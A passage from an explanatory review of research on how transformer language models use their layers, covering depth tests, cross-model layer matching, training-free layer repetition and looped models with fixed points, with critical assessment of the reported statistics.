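In another test, the residual stream at one token was replaced with an uninformative average to see whether the answer changed. Repeating this at every layer shows how deep into the network the model still uses that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem remained important until about the middle layer. The numbers needed for later steps did not remain important any deeper than the others, although they would if the model worked through the calculation layer by layer.

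Neither test rules out step-by-step work. The score includes only effects on later tokens, so it could miss steps the model carries out at the position where it gives the answer. Using it also assumes that harder problems shift the work towards later layers. If a harder problem made the early layers more important, the score would fall, even if the model used more layers overall.

Curth and colleagues designed a more controlled test using stories that link people through a chain of two to ten family relations, with 100 stories for each length. In a two-step story, for example, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The model then completes "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single-token word, so it can't write out intermediate steps.

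In most of the smaller models, logit-lens accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started to rise several layers earlier for short chains. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and patched in vectors from the original version to see where the information went. With longer chains, the models generally began combining information across tokens at an earlier layer, and so used more layers. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues would probably miss this kind of change.

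The evidence is limited because the smaller models did badly on the task and the patching experiments used at most 30 stories per setting. A longer chain also means a longer story, so some of the extra layers may only be carrying information across more text. Curth and colleagues cite a study by Hu and colleagues (2025) that found no systematic link between difficulty and the use of depth on HellaSwag, GSM8K and a mathematics competition. But Hu and colleagues, like Csordás and colleagues, averaged over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide a difference at the few tokens where the reasoning happens.

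Training seems to affect whether models use more layers for harder problems. After Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the link between difficulty and depth became clearer, especially when the training did not preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that further training on arithmetic changed Llama 3.2 3B only slightly, but small transformers they trained on arithmetic from scratch used more layers for deeper calculations. So the transformer design doesn't prevent models from using depth in this way.

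Other work tests whether the steps happen in the expected order. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model might first retrieve France and then Paris. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call an intermediate answer like France a bridge entity. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. At each layer, they copied a vector from the question into a separate prompt that led the model to put the vector's content into words. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the question's subject, and for the final answer at the end of the question.

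| Model | Facts to combine | First bridge entity appears | Final answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 4 | layer 5.4 | layer 9.5 |

These are averages of the earliest layer at which each entity appeared. In Llama 3 8B, the order was as expected with two facts but reversed with four, while GPT-J kept the expected order even with four. Liu and colleagues infer that early layers can retrieve several related facts at once, and that attention in later layers then selects the answer from them. For example, "Eiffel Tower" may be enough to retrieve Paris without first retrieving France. The Llama results are evidence against a circuit in which each step always happens in a later layer than the previous one. They don't show that the model ignores the bridge entity, because an answer can be readable at an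 early layer before the model has selected it.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, reports that some multi-step tasks need a minimum number of layers. Easier parts of a task also appear to finish first. In multiple-choice tests, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers raised the valid options to the top of the predictions and later layers selected one. This pattern fits a rough division of labour by depth better than a strict sequence of single-layer steps.

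### Matching layers between models

If stages belong to ranges of depth, similar stages should appear at similar relative depths in models of different sizes. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the larger model's residual stream at layer $l$ from the smaller model's at layer $m$, and measured the relative error:

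$$\frac{\lVert x_l^{\text{14B}}-f_{lm}(x_m^{\text{1.5B}})\rVert}{\lVert x_l^{\text{14B}}\rVert}$$

The error was generally lowest for pairs of layers at the same relative depth. For instance, layer 14 of the smaller model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, each making a smaller change.

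The matching is stronger evidence for a common order of processing than for the claim that the larger model computes nothing new. The error depends mostly on the largest components of the stream, so a new result that occupied only a small part of the stream would hardly affect the score. The matching also covers only one pair of models from the same family, and Csordás and colleagues say the result needs checking on others. The neuron counts of Lad and colleagues offer some independent support for a common order, since prediction neurons peaked at a similar relative depth in models with 12 to 48 layers.

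Similar patterns appear in models that work on proteins instead of text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the skipping tests on 26 protein models from seven families. Late layers usually had little effect on later computation, and in several families this pattern was clearer in larger models. The main exception was ESM3, whose early layers had the weakest effect. Models that don't process a sequence from left to right had two ranges of layers with low influence, one early and one late.

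### Why the two halves may tolerate reordering differently

In the second half of a model like Llama 3.1 70B, layers may tolerate reordering because they hardly use one another's updates. Consistent with this, Lad and colleagues found that a late MLP in GPT-2 or Pythia adds much the same vector when it runs one step early. This would also explain why late layers can be easy to reorder even when removing them hurts performance.

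Independence doesn't explain well why layers in the first half tolerate swaps, because skipping one of them changes many later updates. Overlapping work is a more plausible explanation, because a moved MLP in the first half behaved more like the one it displaced. Lad and colleagues averaged their swap results over tokens, which may make the early layers look more tolerant than they are. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect on any token, which can reveal a dependence that matters for only a few tokens.

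This difference between the halves may also explain why Calvo González and colleagues found that running layers in parallel pairs did about as much harm as running one long group in parallel. Many of the pairs are in the first half of the model, where layers seem to depend more on each other, while the whole long group is in the second half. A more direct test would run equally long groups from each half of the same model in parallel, with full updates.

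These results suggest that some roles belong to a range of depth rather than a single layer. If ten layers help turn information about meaning into a prediction, moving one of them by a single place may do little harm. A deeper model may have more layers in the same range, which would explain why the performance of the three sizes of Llama2 declined at similar rates when Sun and colleagues counted skipped layers as a share of the total. The layers within a range may still differ. Different prediction neurons promote different tokens, so overwriting one layer with another could lose tokens that only the overwritten layer would have promoted.

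Some roles seem to belong to particular layers. The first layer of Llama 3 8B creates the long vector that the attention sinks depend on, and one layer of Qwen3-32B appears to carry most of the information between tokens. Neighbouring layers can also differ greatly in importance, as layers 6 and 7 of Qwen3-8B did in Garcia's removal tests, and their similar depth can't explain this difference.

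## Repeating layers in a model that was not trained for it

Unlike skipping or replacement, repeating a block keeps every layer of the original model, so any damage must come from the extra passes. More surprisingly, several people have reported that a frozen model scores better on tests when some of its middle layers run twice.

### Seven layers run twice

The best-known case comes from David Noel Ng, a hobbyist. In mid-2024 he took Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and made layers 45 to 51 (counting from 0) run twice without changing any weights. A fine-tuned version with this repetition came top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models on six tests. Ng published the details in *LLM Neuroanatomy* in March 2026.

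Ng got the idea partly from Goliath-120b, which a Hugging Face user had assembled in 2023 by alternating runs of layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. After the first 16 layers of one model, the residual stream went back to layer 8 of the other. In training, no layer had received the output of a later layer. Ng did not think Goliath was a breakthrough, but he was astonished that it worked at all. That it worked suggests that layers can process a residual stream from later in the stack, even one from a different fine-tune of the same base model.

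Ng tested every possible block of layers to find the best one to repeat. A configuration $(i, j)$ runs layers 0 to $j-1$, then returns to layer $i$ and continues to the end. An 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 such configurations. Testing each on the leaderboard's own questions would have taken years on his two gaming graphics cards, so he used two quick tests. The first had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, which the model had to answer immediately, without intermediate steps, with partial credit for nearly correct answers. The second came from EQ-Bench, where the model is given a social scene and rates how strongly a character feels certain emotions.

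Repeating layers 45 to 51 gave the best combined result on the two tests. Ng then applied the same repetition to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted it. He lists the gains as percentages, which match the reported average only if they are percentages of the original scores, so the last column converts them to points.

| Test | Score | Reported gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.67 |
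| BBH (varied reasoning) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.44 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.45 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.15 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.14 |

Other people fine-tuned the repeated-block model further, and by early 2026 the resulting models held the top four places, with averages of 50.77 to 52.08. Most of that improvement came after the repetition, so the ranking is a poor measure of how much the repetition contributed.

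### From heat maps to circuits

Ng plotted each configuration's scores on heat maps, with the start of the repeated block on one axis and its end on the other. On arithmetic, a block could start almost anywhere and still help, provided it ended before about layer 60. Repeating only the first few layers lowered arithmetic scores, as did repeating almost any of the last 20. The emotion scores were patchier. Repeating any of the final ten layers hardly affected them, and one group of blocks that helped started around layer 45 and ended around layer 55.

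He had also tried repeating one middle layer several times, which almost always made the model worse. He put this more strongly when he announced the work under his username, dnhkng, in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, writing that repeating a single layer does nothing and that only blocks of about seven layers work.

Ng infers that the layers in a block work together like the steps of a recipe. Repeating one layer achieves nothing, but repeating the whole block lets the model refine its result a second time. On this view, training forms discrete circuits several layers long, and the heat maps show where they begin and end.

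His best example is a scan of GLM-4.7, a newer open model. Repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended between about layer 43 and layer 46, and some of the shorter blocks made it worse. A circuit with fixed boundaries would produce this pattern. But the arithmetic map for Qwen2-72B fits the idea poorly, because most starting points worked. Most should fail if a repeated block has to contain a complete circuit and no part of the neighbouring ones.

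The failure of repeating single layers also has simpler explanations, which don't require neighbouring layers to form a sequence of steps. A second pass through one layer out of 80 may change too little to show up in 16 questions. Repeating the layer many times pushes the residual stream further in much the same direction, which is how Sun and colleagues explain the collapse of models filled with copies of the centre layer.

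### Single layers in later scans

Ng's own later results undercut the single-layer claim. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, which Ng published in the same month, he scanned Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model. He searched not only single blocks but also combinations of several blocks and single layers repeated up to eight times, evaluating 3,024 of the combinations directly. He then re-measured 397 of the most promising configurations on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotion scenarios. Only four offered the best score for their size:

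| Layers repeated | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.0179 | 0.0945 | 0.1124 |
| 31–33 | 0.0207 | 0.0972 | 0.1179 |
| 30–34 | 0.0279 | 0.0979 | 0.1257 |
| 26–33 | 0.0279 | 0.1009 | 0.1288 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gave 87 percent of the largest combined gain. Ng acknowledges that this is both a block and a single-layer repeat, but still reads the table as evidence of a core circuit around layers 30 to 34. If that circuit worked only as a whole, repeating part of it should give little benefit, but layer 33 alone gives most of the gain and the other layers each add a little.

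*One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes the same kind of scan on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Of 35 single-layer repeats, 14 beat the intact model. Repeating layer 21 raised the combined score by 11.9 percent, from 1.054 to 1.179. The post suggests that layers in small models are less specialised, so repeating one can help without repeating its neighbours. This explanation can't account for the result for the 27B model, where, according to the post, single-layer repeats rarely help.

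The highest score on Qwen3-4B came from repeating layers 14 through 35, the last layer in the model. This is hard to reconcile with both authors' view that the last layers convert the result back into words and so must not run twice.

Ng thinks repetition works because the middle layers share a format that does not depend on the language of the text. He compared two English sentences and their Chinese translations at each layer of Qwen3.5-27B. The average cosine similarity was 0.920 between a sentence and its translation, and 0.882 between different sentences in the same language. Even with many more sentences, this comparison would show only that translations have similar representations at the same depth. Repetition requires that a layer can use a residual stream from a greater depth, which the comparison does not test.

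### What a large search can produce

The best of thousands of configurations will appear to beat the intact model even if none of them has a real effect. If their errors were random and independent, the best of 3,240 would be expected to score about 3.5 standard errors above the intact model by luck alone. Overlapping blocks tend to have similar errors, which lowers that figure somewhat. With only 16 questions, chance also has a large effect on each score. The blogger's gain of 0.126 on Qwen3-4B is about what two more fully correct arithmetic answers would add.

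In the scan of Qwen3.5-27B, the best single block on the small tests was layers 24 to 34, with a combined gain of 0.2104, and the best combination of blocks gained 0.2397. On the larger tests, no configuration gained more than 0.1288. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the questions also changed. Repeating layer 33 raised the emotion score by 0.0945 on the larger set, although no single-layer repeat had raised it by more than 0.0131 on the 16 scenarios in the small test. Selecting configurations for their high scores on the small tests would not produce such an increase, so either the small test missed a large effect or the two measurements differed in some other way.

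The leaderboard result is better evidence, because Ng did not use the leaderboard's tests to choose the block and five of the six scores still rose. But it covers only one model, with an average gain of 1.14 points and no error estimate. A reader who tried the same repetition on a homemade set of questions reported a gain of only 0.006 on a score of 0.539, but a much larger gain from running layers 48 to 53 three times. Both results are weak evidence, because an AI model had written some of the questions.

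Ng published this work on his blog and never submitted it for peer review. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025), which was peer-reviewed, found that repeating the initial attention sublayers once or twice, without their MLPs, often improved performance considerably, with or without further training. This does not contradict Ng's scans, because attention and the MLP may respond differently to repetition, but it is evidence against a general rule that early layers should run only once.

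### Layers as steps of a differential equation

Repeating a block in full adds a second complete update that the later layers never received in training. Write $g(x)$ for the output of the block and $F(x) = g(x) - x$ for everything it adds. One pass gives $x + F(x)$, while two give

$$x + F(x) + F\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, try to avoid this overshoot. They treat $F(x)$ as a velocity and imagine the residual stream moving continuously according to the differential equation

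$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x)$$

Euler's method approximates the solution of such an equation in short steps. From the current $x$, it computes the velocity, moves along it for a time $h$, and repeats. An ordinary pass through the block, $x + F(x)$, is a single Euler step with $h = 1$. Running the block $K$ times in full therefore carries the stream to time $K$, although the later layers expect the stream at time 1. Chen and colleagues instead take $K$ smaller steps that add up to time 1, replacing $x$ at each step with

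$$x + \frac{1}{K}\big(g(x) - x\big)$$

They argue that this comes closer to the endpoint the network was already approximating. Smaller steps usually do bring Euler's method closer to the exact solution, but the later layers were trained on the result of one full step.

Layers P and Q from the reordering example show the difference. P adds $a$ to $b$, then Q adds $b$ to $c$. The stream starts at $(a, b, c) = (1, 0, 0)$. As a block, the two layers add $a$ to $b$ and $a + b$ to $c$. In the differential equation, $b$ grows at rate 1 and $c$ at rate $1 + t$, so the exact solution at time 1 has $c = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$.

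| Version | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| One pass (original) | 1 | 1 |
| Two full passes | 2 | 3 |
| Two half-steps | 1 | 1.25 |
| Four quarter-steps | 1 | 1.375 |
| Exact solution | 1 | 1.5 |

The half-steps give a later layer, which was trained on $c = 1$, a value much closer to 1 than two full passes do. But taking more, smaller steps moves $c$ away from 1 and towards 1.5.

Chen and colleagues' own small test network behaves similarly. Its average squared error was 0.015 with one ordinary pass, 0.36 with two half-steps and 1.04 with eight smaller steps. Repeating full passes was far worse, with errors of 2.88 for two passes and 335 for eight. Chen and colleagues emphasise this difference between smaller steps and full passes, but even two half-steps made the error 24 times as large as it was with one ordinary pass.

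Chen and colleagues also tried more accurate ways of solving the equation, such as the midpoint method and fourth-order Runge–Kutta. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, these methods scored 0.65 to 0.92 points lower than two damped Euler steps, and slightly lower than the unmodified model. They should have done better than Euler's method if the gain came from following the equation more closely. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repeated block does not behave like the smooth system these methods assume.

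A simpler reason why damping is safer is that it barely changes the output. With two half-steps, the result differs from an ordinary pass by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[F\big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x)\big) - F(x)\Big]$$

This is half the change in the block's update when half of that update is added to its input in advance. If the block does not respond to what it writes, the difference is zero, so any benefit must come from that response. This argument does not require a differential equation. The paper's preferred method stays even closer to the original by averaging the damped result with the ordinary output. For P and Q, an equal average gives $c = 1.125$.

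### How much damped repetition gains

Scores fall quickly as the number of full passes grows. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 28-layer model, six full passes through the four middle layers lowered the average score on 16 tests from 55.60 to 37.89. The damped version stayed fairly stable up to 24 passes.

It's less clear that full repetition does harm with only two passes. One of the paper's tables reports a gain of 0.51 points for two full passes, almost the same as the gain from damping. But elsewhere the paper reports that full repetition gets steadily worse with each pass, which would rule out a gain at two. It also lists the same 0.51 as the result of the damped method, so the table entry may be a mistake.

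Chen and colleagues also varied the number of middle layers that they repeated, using two damped steps:

| Layers repeated | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

The ranking of the shorter blocks could easily be noise, so the peak at four layers is weak evidence of another, shorter circuit. Chen and colleagues warn that the 16-test average is unreliable for differences below one point. In their own search, repeating layers 7 to 10 of the same model gained 0.92 points on the 16 tests but lost 1.38 on MMLU, and repeating a block in the 0.6B model gained 1.33 and lost 1.21. The collapse when the whole model repeats is far too large to be noise.

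The position of the repeated block matters less than one would expect if the block had to match the boundaries of a circuit. Chen and colleagues tried repeating 16 different four-layer blocks in Qwen3-4B-Base, and 13 of them raised the average. On the 1.7B model, 9 of 17 did, about as many as would by chance if repetition had no effect.

### One recipe or the best of many

The main results cover 45 combinations of model and test, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro. Damped repetition raised the score by more than 0.3 points in 27 of them, lowered it by more than 0.3 in six, and changed it by no more than 0.3 in the other 12. The largest gain, calculated before rounding, was 2.64 points, from 57.14 to 59.79.

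Chen and colleagues state that they used one recipe throughout, with no tuning for individual models or tests, but their appendices contradict this. For each combination of model and test, they searched over the position and width of the block, the number of steps and other settings, in about 720 trials in all. The listed settings vary even within a model. In Llama-3.2-3B, they repeated layers 12 to 15 for two of the tests, 16 to 19 for MMLU and 20 to 23 for OpenBookQA, a science test. The recipe also calls for repeating one layer at a time in models with mixture-of-experts layers, where each token uses only a few of many MLPs, but several of the best results for such models come from repeating whole blocks.

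The main results are therefore the best that a search found for each combination. The search averaged about 16 trials per combination, enough to find a small gain in most cases even if repetition did nothing on average. Chen and colleagues also checked candidates on MMLU and discarded those that scored worse on it, which removes some lucky results but makes the remaining ones look more consistent. The count of 27 out of 45 mainly shows how often a search can find a helpful setting, and is much weaker evidence of how well a fixed recipe would do.

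One experiment comes closer to a fixed recipe because its settings, layers 22 to 24 and two damped steps, were chosen before any scoring. It used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model. The main table shows gains on all eight accuracy benchmarks, from 0.19 points on HellaSwag to 1.14 on CommonsenseQA. However, the choice of which results to report was not fixed in advance. The experiment covered 19 benchmarks, and the fuller table in the appendix includes only those where this method or an alternative solver gained. Even in that table, the damped method lost 1.51 points on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions.

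Most of these gains also amount to only a few questions. The main GPQA set has 448 questions, so the 0.22-point gain is one extra correct answer, and the 2.01-point gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same test is nine. Chen and colleagues give no standard errors for any of the scores. They report how much results vary between repeated runs, but that doesn't cover the chance variation from which questions a test contains.

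### Averaging the passes

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) reached similar results in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. They started from a different idea, that each layer refines a shared estimate, much as Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks, so extra passes should refine it further. They tested this on WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous pronouns, by running blocks of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three times in full. Every choice of first and last layer for the block scored below the intact model's 68.75 percent, and some fell almost to chance.

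Ng's two full passes helped a much larger model. The extra pass, the different tests and the size of the model may all help explain the contrast. If each layer of a deeper model makes a smaller change, as Csordás and colleagues suggest, repeating a few layers should overshoot less.

Lys and colleagues then kept the result closer to normal by averaging. After each pass, the simplest version replaces the residual stream with the average of the ordinary output and the outputs of all the loops so far:

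$$\hat{h}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the ordinary output and $h^{(t)}$ the output of loop $t$. For each model, they chose the best block on WinoGrande and used it on every other test. The chosen blocks lay at about 40 to 60 percent of the depth, including layers 10 to 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Gemma 2 2B | Intact | With averaged loops | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
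| WinoGrande | 68.75 | 69.53 | 1.3 |
| ARC, easy | 80.30 | 80.01 | 0.8 |
| ARC, challenge | 52.82 | 53.41 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 25.02 | 26.00 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 74.51 | 74.70 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 53.93 | 54.49 | 3.6 |

The gains are smaller than the standard errors, and the WinoGrande gain also came from a search. But both versions of the model answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could detect a smaller difference than these standard errors suggest. The other tests used fixed blocks, which makes their small gains more credible than if each test had its own search. The larger Gemma model mostly improved by even less, and Llama 3 8B did better on some tests and worse on others.

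As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the change caused by looping with random noise of the same size, and the scores usually stayed the same or fell slightly. If the gains from looping are real, they therefore depend on what the layers compute and not just on disturbing the residual stream. This fits the idea of refinement, but it would also fit a circuit that benefits from running twice.

### Layer by layer or block by block

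Layers 1, 2 and 3 can be run twice as a block (1-2-3-1-2-3) or with each layer repeated in turn (1-1-2-2-3-3). Ng's recipe idea implies that repeating the block should work better, because layer 1 receives layer 3's output only in that order. If repeating each layer in turn works just as well, the benefit can't depend on a complete second pass.

Chen and colleagues report broadly similar results from the two methods in dense models, which have no mixture-of-experts layers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two damped steps gave an average score of 56.35 when applied layer by layer and 56.11 when applied to the block, compared with 55.60 for the intact model. The layer-by-layer version did worse on MMLU. Both gains in the average are small enough to be noise, so the similar scores may mean only that neither method has much effect.

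The comparison is harder to interpret with more steps. Chen and colleagues call three layer-by-layer steps catastrophic, citing a loss of 5 points on Qwen3-4B-Base. But that run used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, while the block version it was compared with did not. With plain damped steps on the 1.7B model, three, four or six steps per layer left the average only 0.3 to 0.6 points below the intact model's.

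Damping also makes the comparison a weak test of Ng's claim. Two half-steps add up to roughly one ordinary update, so the model never carries out the recipe twice in full. With P and Q, applying half-steps to each layer in turn gives $c = 1$, the original value, because neither layer responds to its own output. Applying them to the block gives 1.25, because Q's second half-step uses what P has written since Q's first. The two methods can therefore give different results, but damping keeps the difference small.

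The near-equality is weak evidence against the claim that only repeating whole blocks helps. Ng's own result for layer 33 is more direct evidence, because repeating that layer in full, without repeating its neighbours, gave most of the available gain. Neither result shows that the layers inside a block work independently, or that repeating a longer block never helps more.

A fairer test would compare two ways of running layers 45 to 51 of Qwen2-72B twice, either repeating the whole block or repeating each layer before moving to the next, on the same large set of questions. The reader who reran Ng's experiment tried something close to this and found that doubling each layer also helped, and that running the layers of a block backwards made little difference. These results are a reason to run the fairer test, but they can't replace it because the reader used home-made questions and reported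 no scores for these variants.

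## Models trained with repeated or shuffled layers

A frozen model may do badly when its layers are rearranged because the layers have fixed roles, or because they handle unfamiliar input poorly. Training a model with repeated or shuffled layers helps to separate these explanations, because the layers receive the unusual inputs during training. Distinct roles should fade under such training if they exist only because each layer runs once in a fixed place, but they should form again if they come from the task of predicting text.

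Universal Transformers (2019) apply one shared block of layers repeatedly. ALBERT (2020), a compact relative of BERT, uses the same weights in every layer. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) point out in *There Is No Free Loop* that this reduces the number of weights but not the amount of computation.

### A fixed point for every layer

Looped language models are trained to run a block of layers several times for each token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four of the newer ones in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*.

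| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Passes in training | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | Trained from scratch |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Trained from scratch |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Converted from Llama-3.2-1B |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Trained from scratch |

In Ouro, each pass receives only the output of the previous one. In the other three, each pass also receives the output of the layers before the loop, which reintroduces information about the text. Researchers call this input injection. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, treat it as the key difference between kinds of looped model.

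A loop is at a fixed point when another pass would leave its output unchanged. Its layers may still be changing the residual stream a lot. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, and the loop has two layers, the first of which halves the number and the second of which adds 3.

| Pass | After the halving layer | After the adding layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
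| 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.63 |
| Limit | 3 | 6 |

At the limit, the halving layer subtracts 3 in every pass and the adding layer adds it back, so the number is always 3 after the halving layer and 6 after the adding layer.

Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any loop. Write the layers as functions $L_1, \dots, L_k$ and suppose that the loop has reached a fixed point $X$:

$$L_k(\cdots L_2(L_1(X))\cdots) = X$$

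Apply $L_1$ to both sides and call its output $Y = L_1(X)$. Then

$$L_1(L_k(\cdots L_2(Y)\cdots)) = Y$$

So $Y$, the stream after the first layer, is also a fixed point of the same cycle started one layer later. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, and $X$ and $Y$ need not be equal.

The loop in the example shows that a whole pass can be dispensable even though neither of its layers is, a distinction that skipping experiments might miss. Once the loop has settled, one pass more or fewer makes no difference. But leaving the halving layer out of every pass would make the number grow by 3 each time, and leaving out the adding layer would shrink it towards 0.

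To see whether real models settle in this way, Blayney and colleagues ran 256 GSM8K problems, with their solutions, through each model for 128 passes. For layer $l$ in pass $r$, they measured the distance from the residual stream $h_{l,r}$ to the stream at the same layer in the last pass:

$$\lVert h_{l,r} - h_{l,128} \rVert$$

This distance has to be zero at pass 128, but how soon it becomes small is informative. It shrank quickly in Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, while Ouro kept drifting. Even in the stable models, a few tokens behave differently, for example by oscillating. In Huginn, these made up about 0.02 percent of tokens without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the problem) and 0.14 percent with a long one. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye.

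When the stream settles, attention has to settle too. Write $X_t$ for a layer's attention input in pass $t$ and $P_t$ for the resulting attention pattern, the table of how much each token takes from each other token. The weights are the same in every pass, so only a change in the input can change the pattern, and the change is at most

$$\lVert P_t - P_{t-1} \rVert \le \frac{b\,\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert$$

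where $b$ is an upper limit on the size of the input, $\kappa$ measures the size of the weights that compute the attention scores, and $d$ is the width of an attention head. Comparisons over eight passes agreed with this. A layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other passes, and this was true even of Ouro, although its stream had not settled.

However, a fixed point isn't evidence that a model has learned anything, because untrained models can reach one too. Blayney and colleagues also looped 12-layer models with random weights. Most versions settled when they had input injection, though not the one that normalised its vectors the way Ouro does, and none settled without input injection.

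They explain part of this by splitting one pass into a linear part and a remainder $R$:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + C\,e + R$$

Here $x_t$ is the stream entering pass $t$, $e$ is the injected input, and $A$ and $C$ are matrices. When the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has a size below 1, repeated multiplication by $A$ shrinks the effect of the starting point toward zero. Without injection, $A$ leaves the stream unchanged, so the eigenvalue's size is 1 and the effect does not fade. In the retrofitted Llama, the size is 0.48. If the remainder had no effect, ten passes would shrink an initial difference to roughly a thousandth of its original value.

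### The stages return in every pass

The layers' behavior within each pass is better evidence about their roles. Blayney and colleagues scored how widely each layer spreads its attention. The score is 0 when every token attends to a single position and 1 when each attends equally to all the positions available to it.

Within each pass, Ouro's scores change in much the same way as a Llama model's do over its whole depth. Parcae's scores resemble those of a single-pass control model with the same design. In the retrofitted models, the layers before and after the loop keep the original model's opening and final stages, and the loop repeats the middle stages.

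Other tests gave broadly similar results. Blayney and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answers to science questions from the residual stream. The probes were most accurate in the middle of a pass, while logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. Ouro has no layers after its loop, so each pass ends with something close to a prediction. In later passes, its logit-lens accuracy first falls and then recovers, as the early layers convert the prediction back into a form that the middle layers can use. A model can evidently learn to repeat its last layers, although Ng thought that they must not run twice.

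Huginn is the exception, since its attention scores don't match those of any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of. They attribute this to Huginn's repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents the very long first-token vector that attention sinks depend on. As evidence, they report that removing the MLP that creates this vector from an ordinary model also changed that model's stages.

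The retrofitted models inherited their stages from ordinary models, so they show only that looping did not erase those stages. Ouro and Parcae are better evidence that the stages form again, because they began from random weights. But Ouro's training also rewarded good predictions after every pass, and that alone could make each pass resemble a complete model. Blayney and colleagues report further evidence from small models that they trained with a reward only for the final prediction, so this objection does not apply to them.

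A layer can therefore run four or 32 times without losing its role, as long as it keeps the same position relative to the other layers in the loop.

### When the cycle drifts

Ouro was less consistent when it ran more than the four passes used in training. Its layers' attention scores moved further and further from their trained values, so the stages no longer kept their trained pattern. Earlier tests by Ouro's developers had found that extra passes also reduce its performance. Huginn's performance stays level or improves with extra passes.

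Ouro and Huginn differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained several versions of a Parcae model with 140 million weights, replacing the matrix $A$ with a single number between 0.25 and 1. Training used a varying number of passes, averaging 8 and never exceeding 16. When $A$ was 0.25, the stages and the perplexity stayed steady up to 128 passes. When it was 1, the residual stream kept growing, the stages drifted, and perplexity rose once the model ran more passes than it had in training.

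This is good evidence that stability preserves the stages. But a stable model doesn't necessarily benefit from more passes, because once a loop reaches its fixed point, further passes don't change its output. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether reaching a fixed point helps or restricts reasoning.

### What changes between passes

Before a loop settles, its passes can do different things with the same weights. In Huginn, probes for the right answer improved over roughly the first ten passes, then levelled off. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a looped model's answer will be correct. Probes trained on the second or third pass worked on the fourth with no measurable loss, while those trained on the first pass lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy. The later passes therefore seem to share a format that the first pass has not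 fully reached, though the paper notes that differences in scale could produce the same pattern.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) tests models on following a chain of links from one item to the next. In most training runs, the looped models followed about one link per pass when they had enough passes, and several per pass when they didn't. Probes could read the intermediate items, and patching confirmed that the model used them. The steps are spread across passes, so the same layers carry out the first step and the last.

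*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a model that runs two layers eight times to follow eight links. The prediction read out after each pass mostly advanced one link at a time for some inputs and two at a time for others. Knowing which layer is running is therefore not enough to tell which step of a calculation it is carrying out.

### Repeated layers compared with new ones

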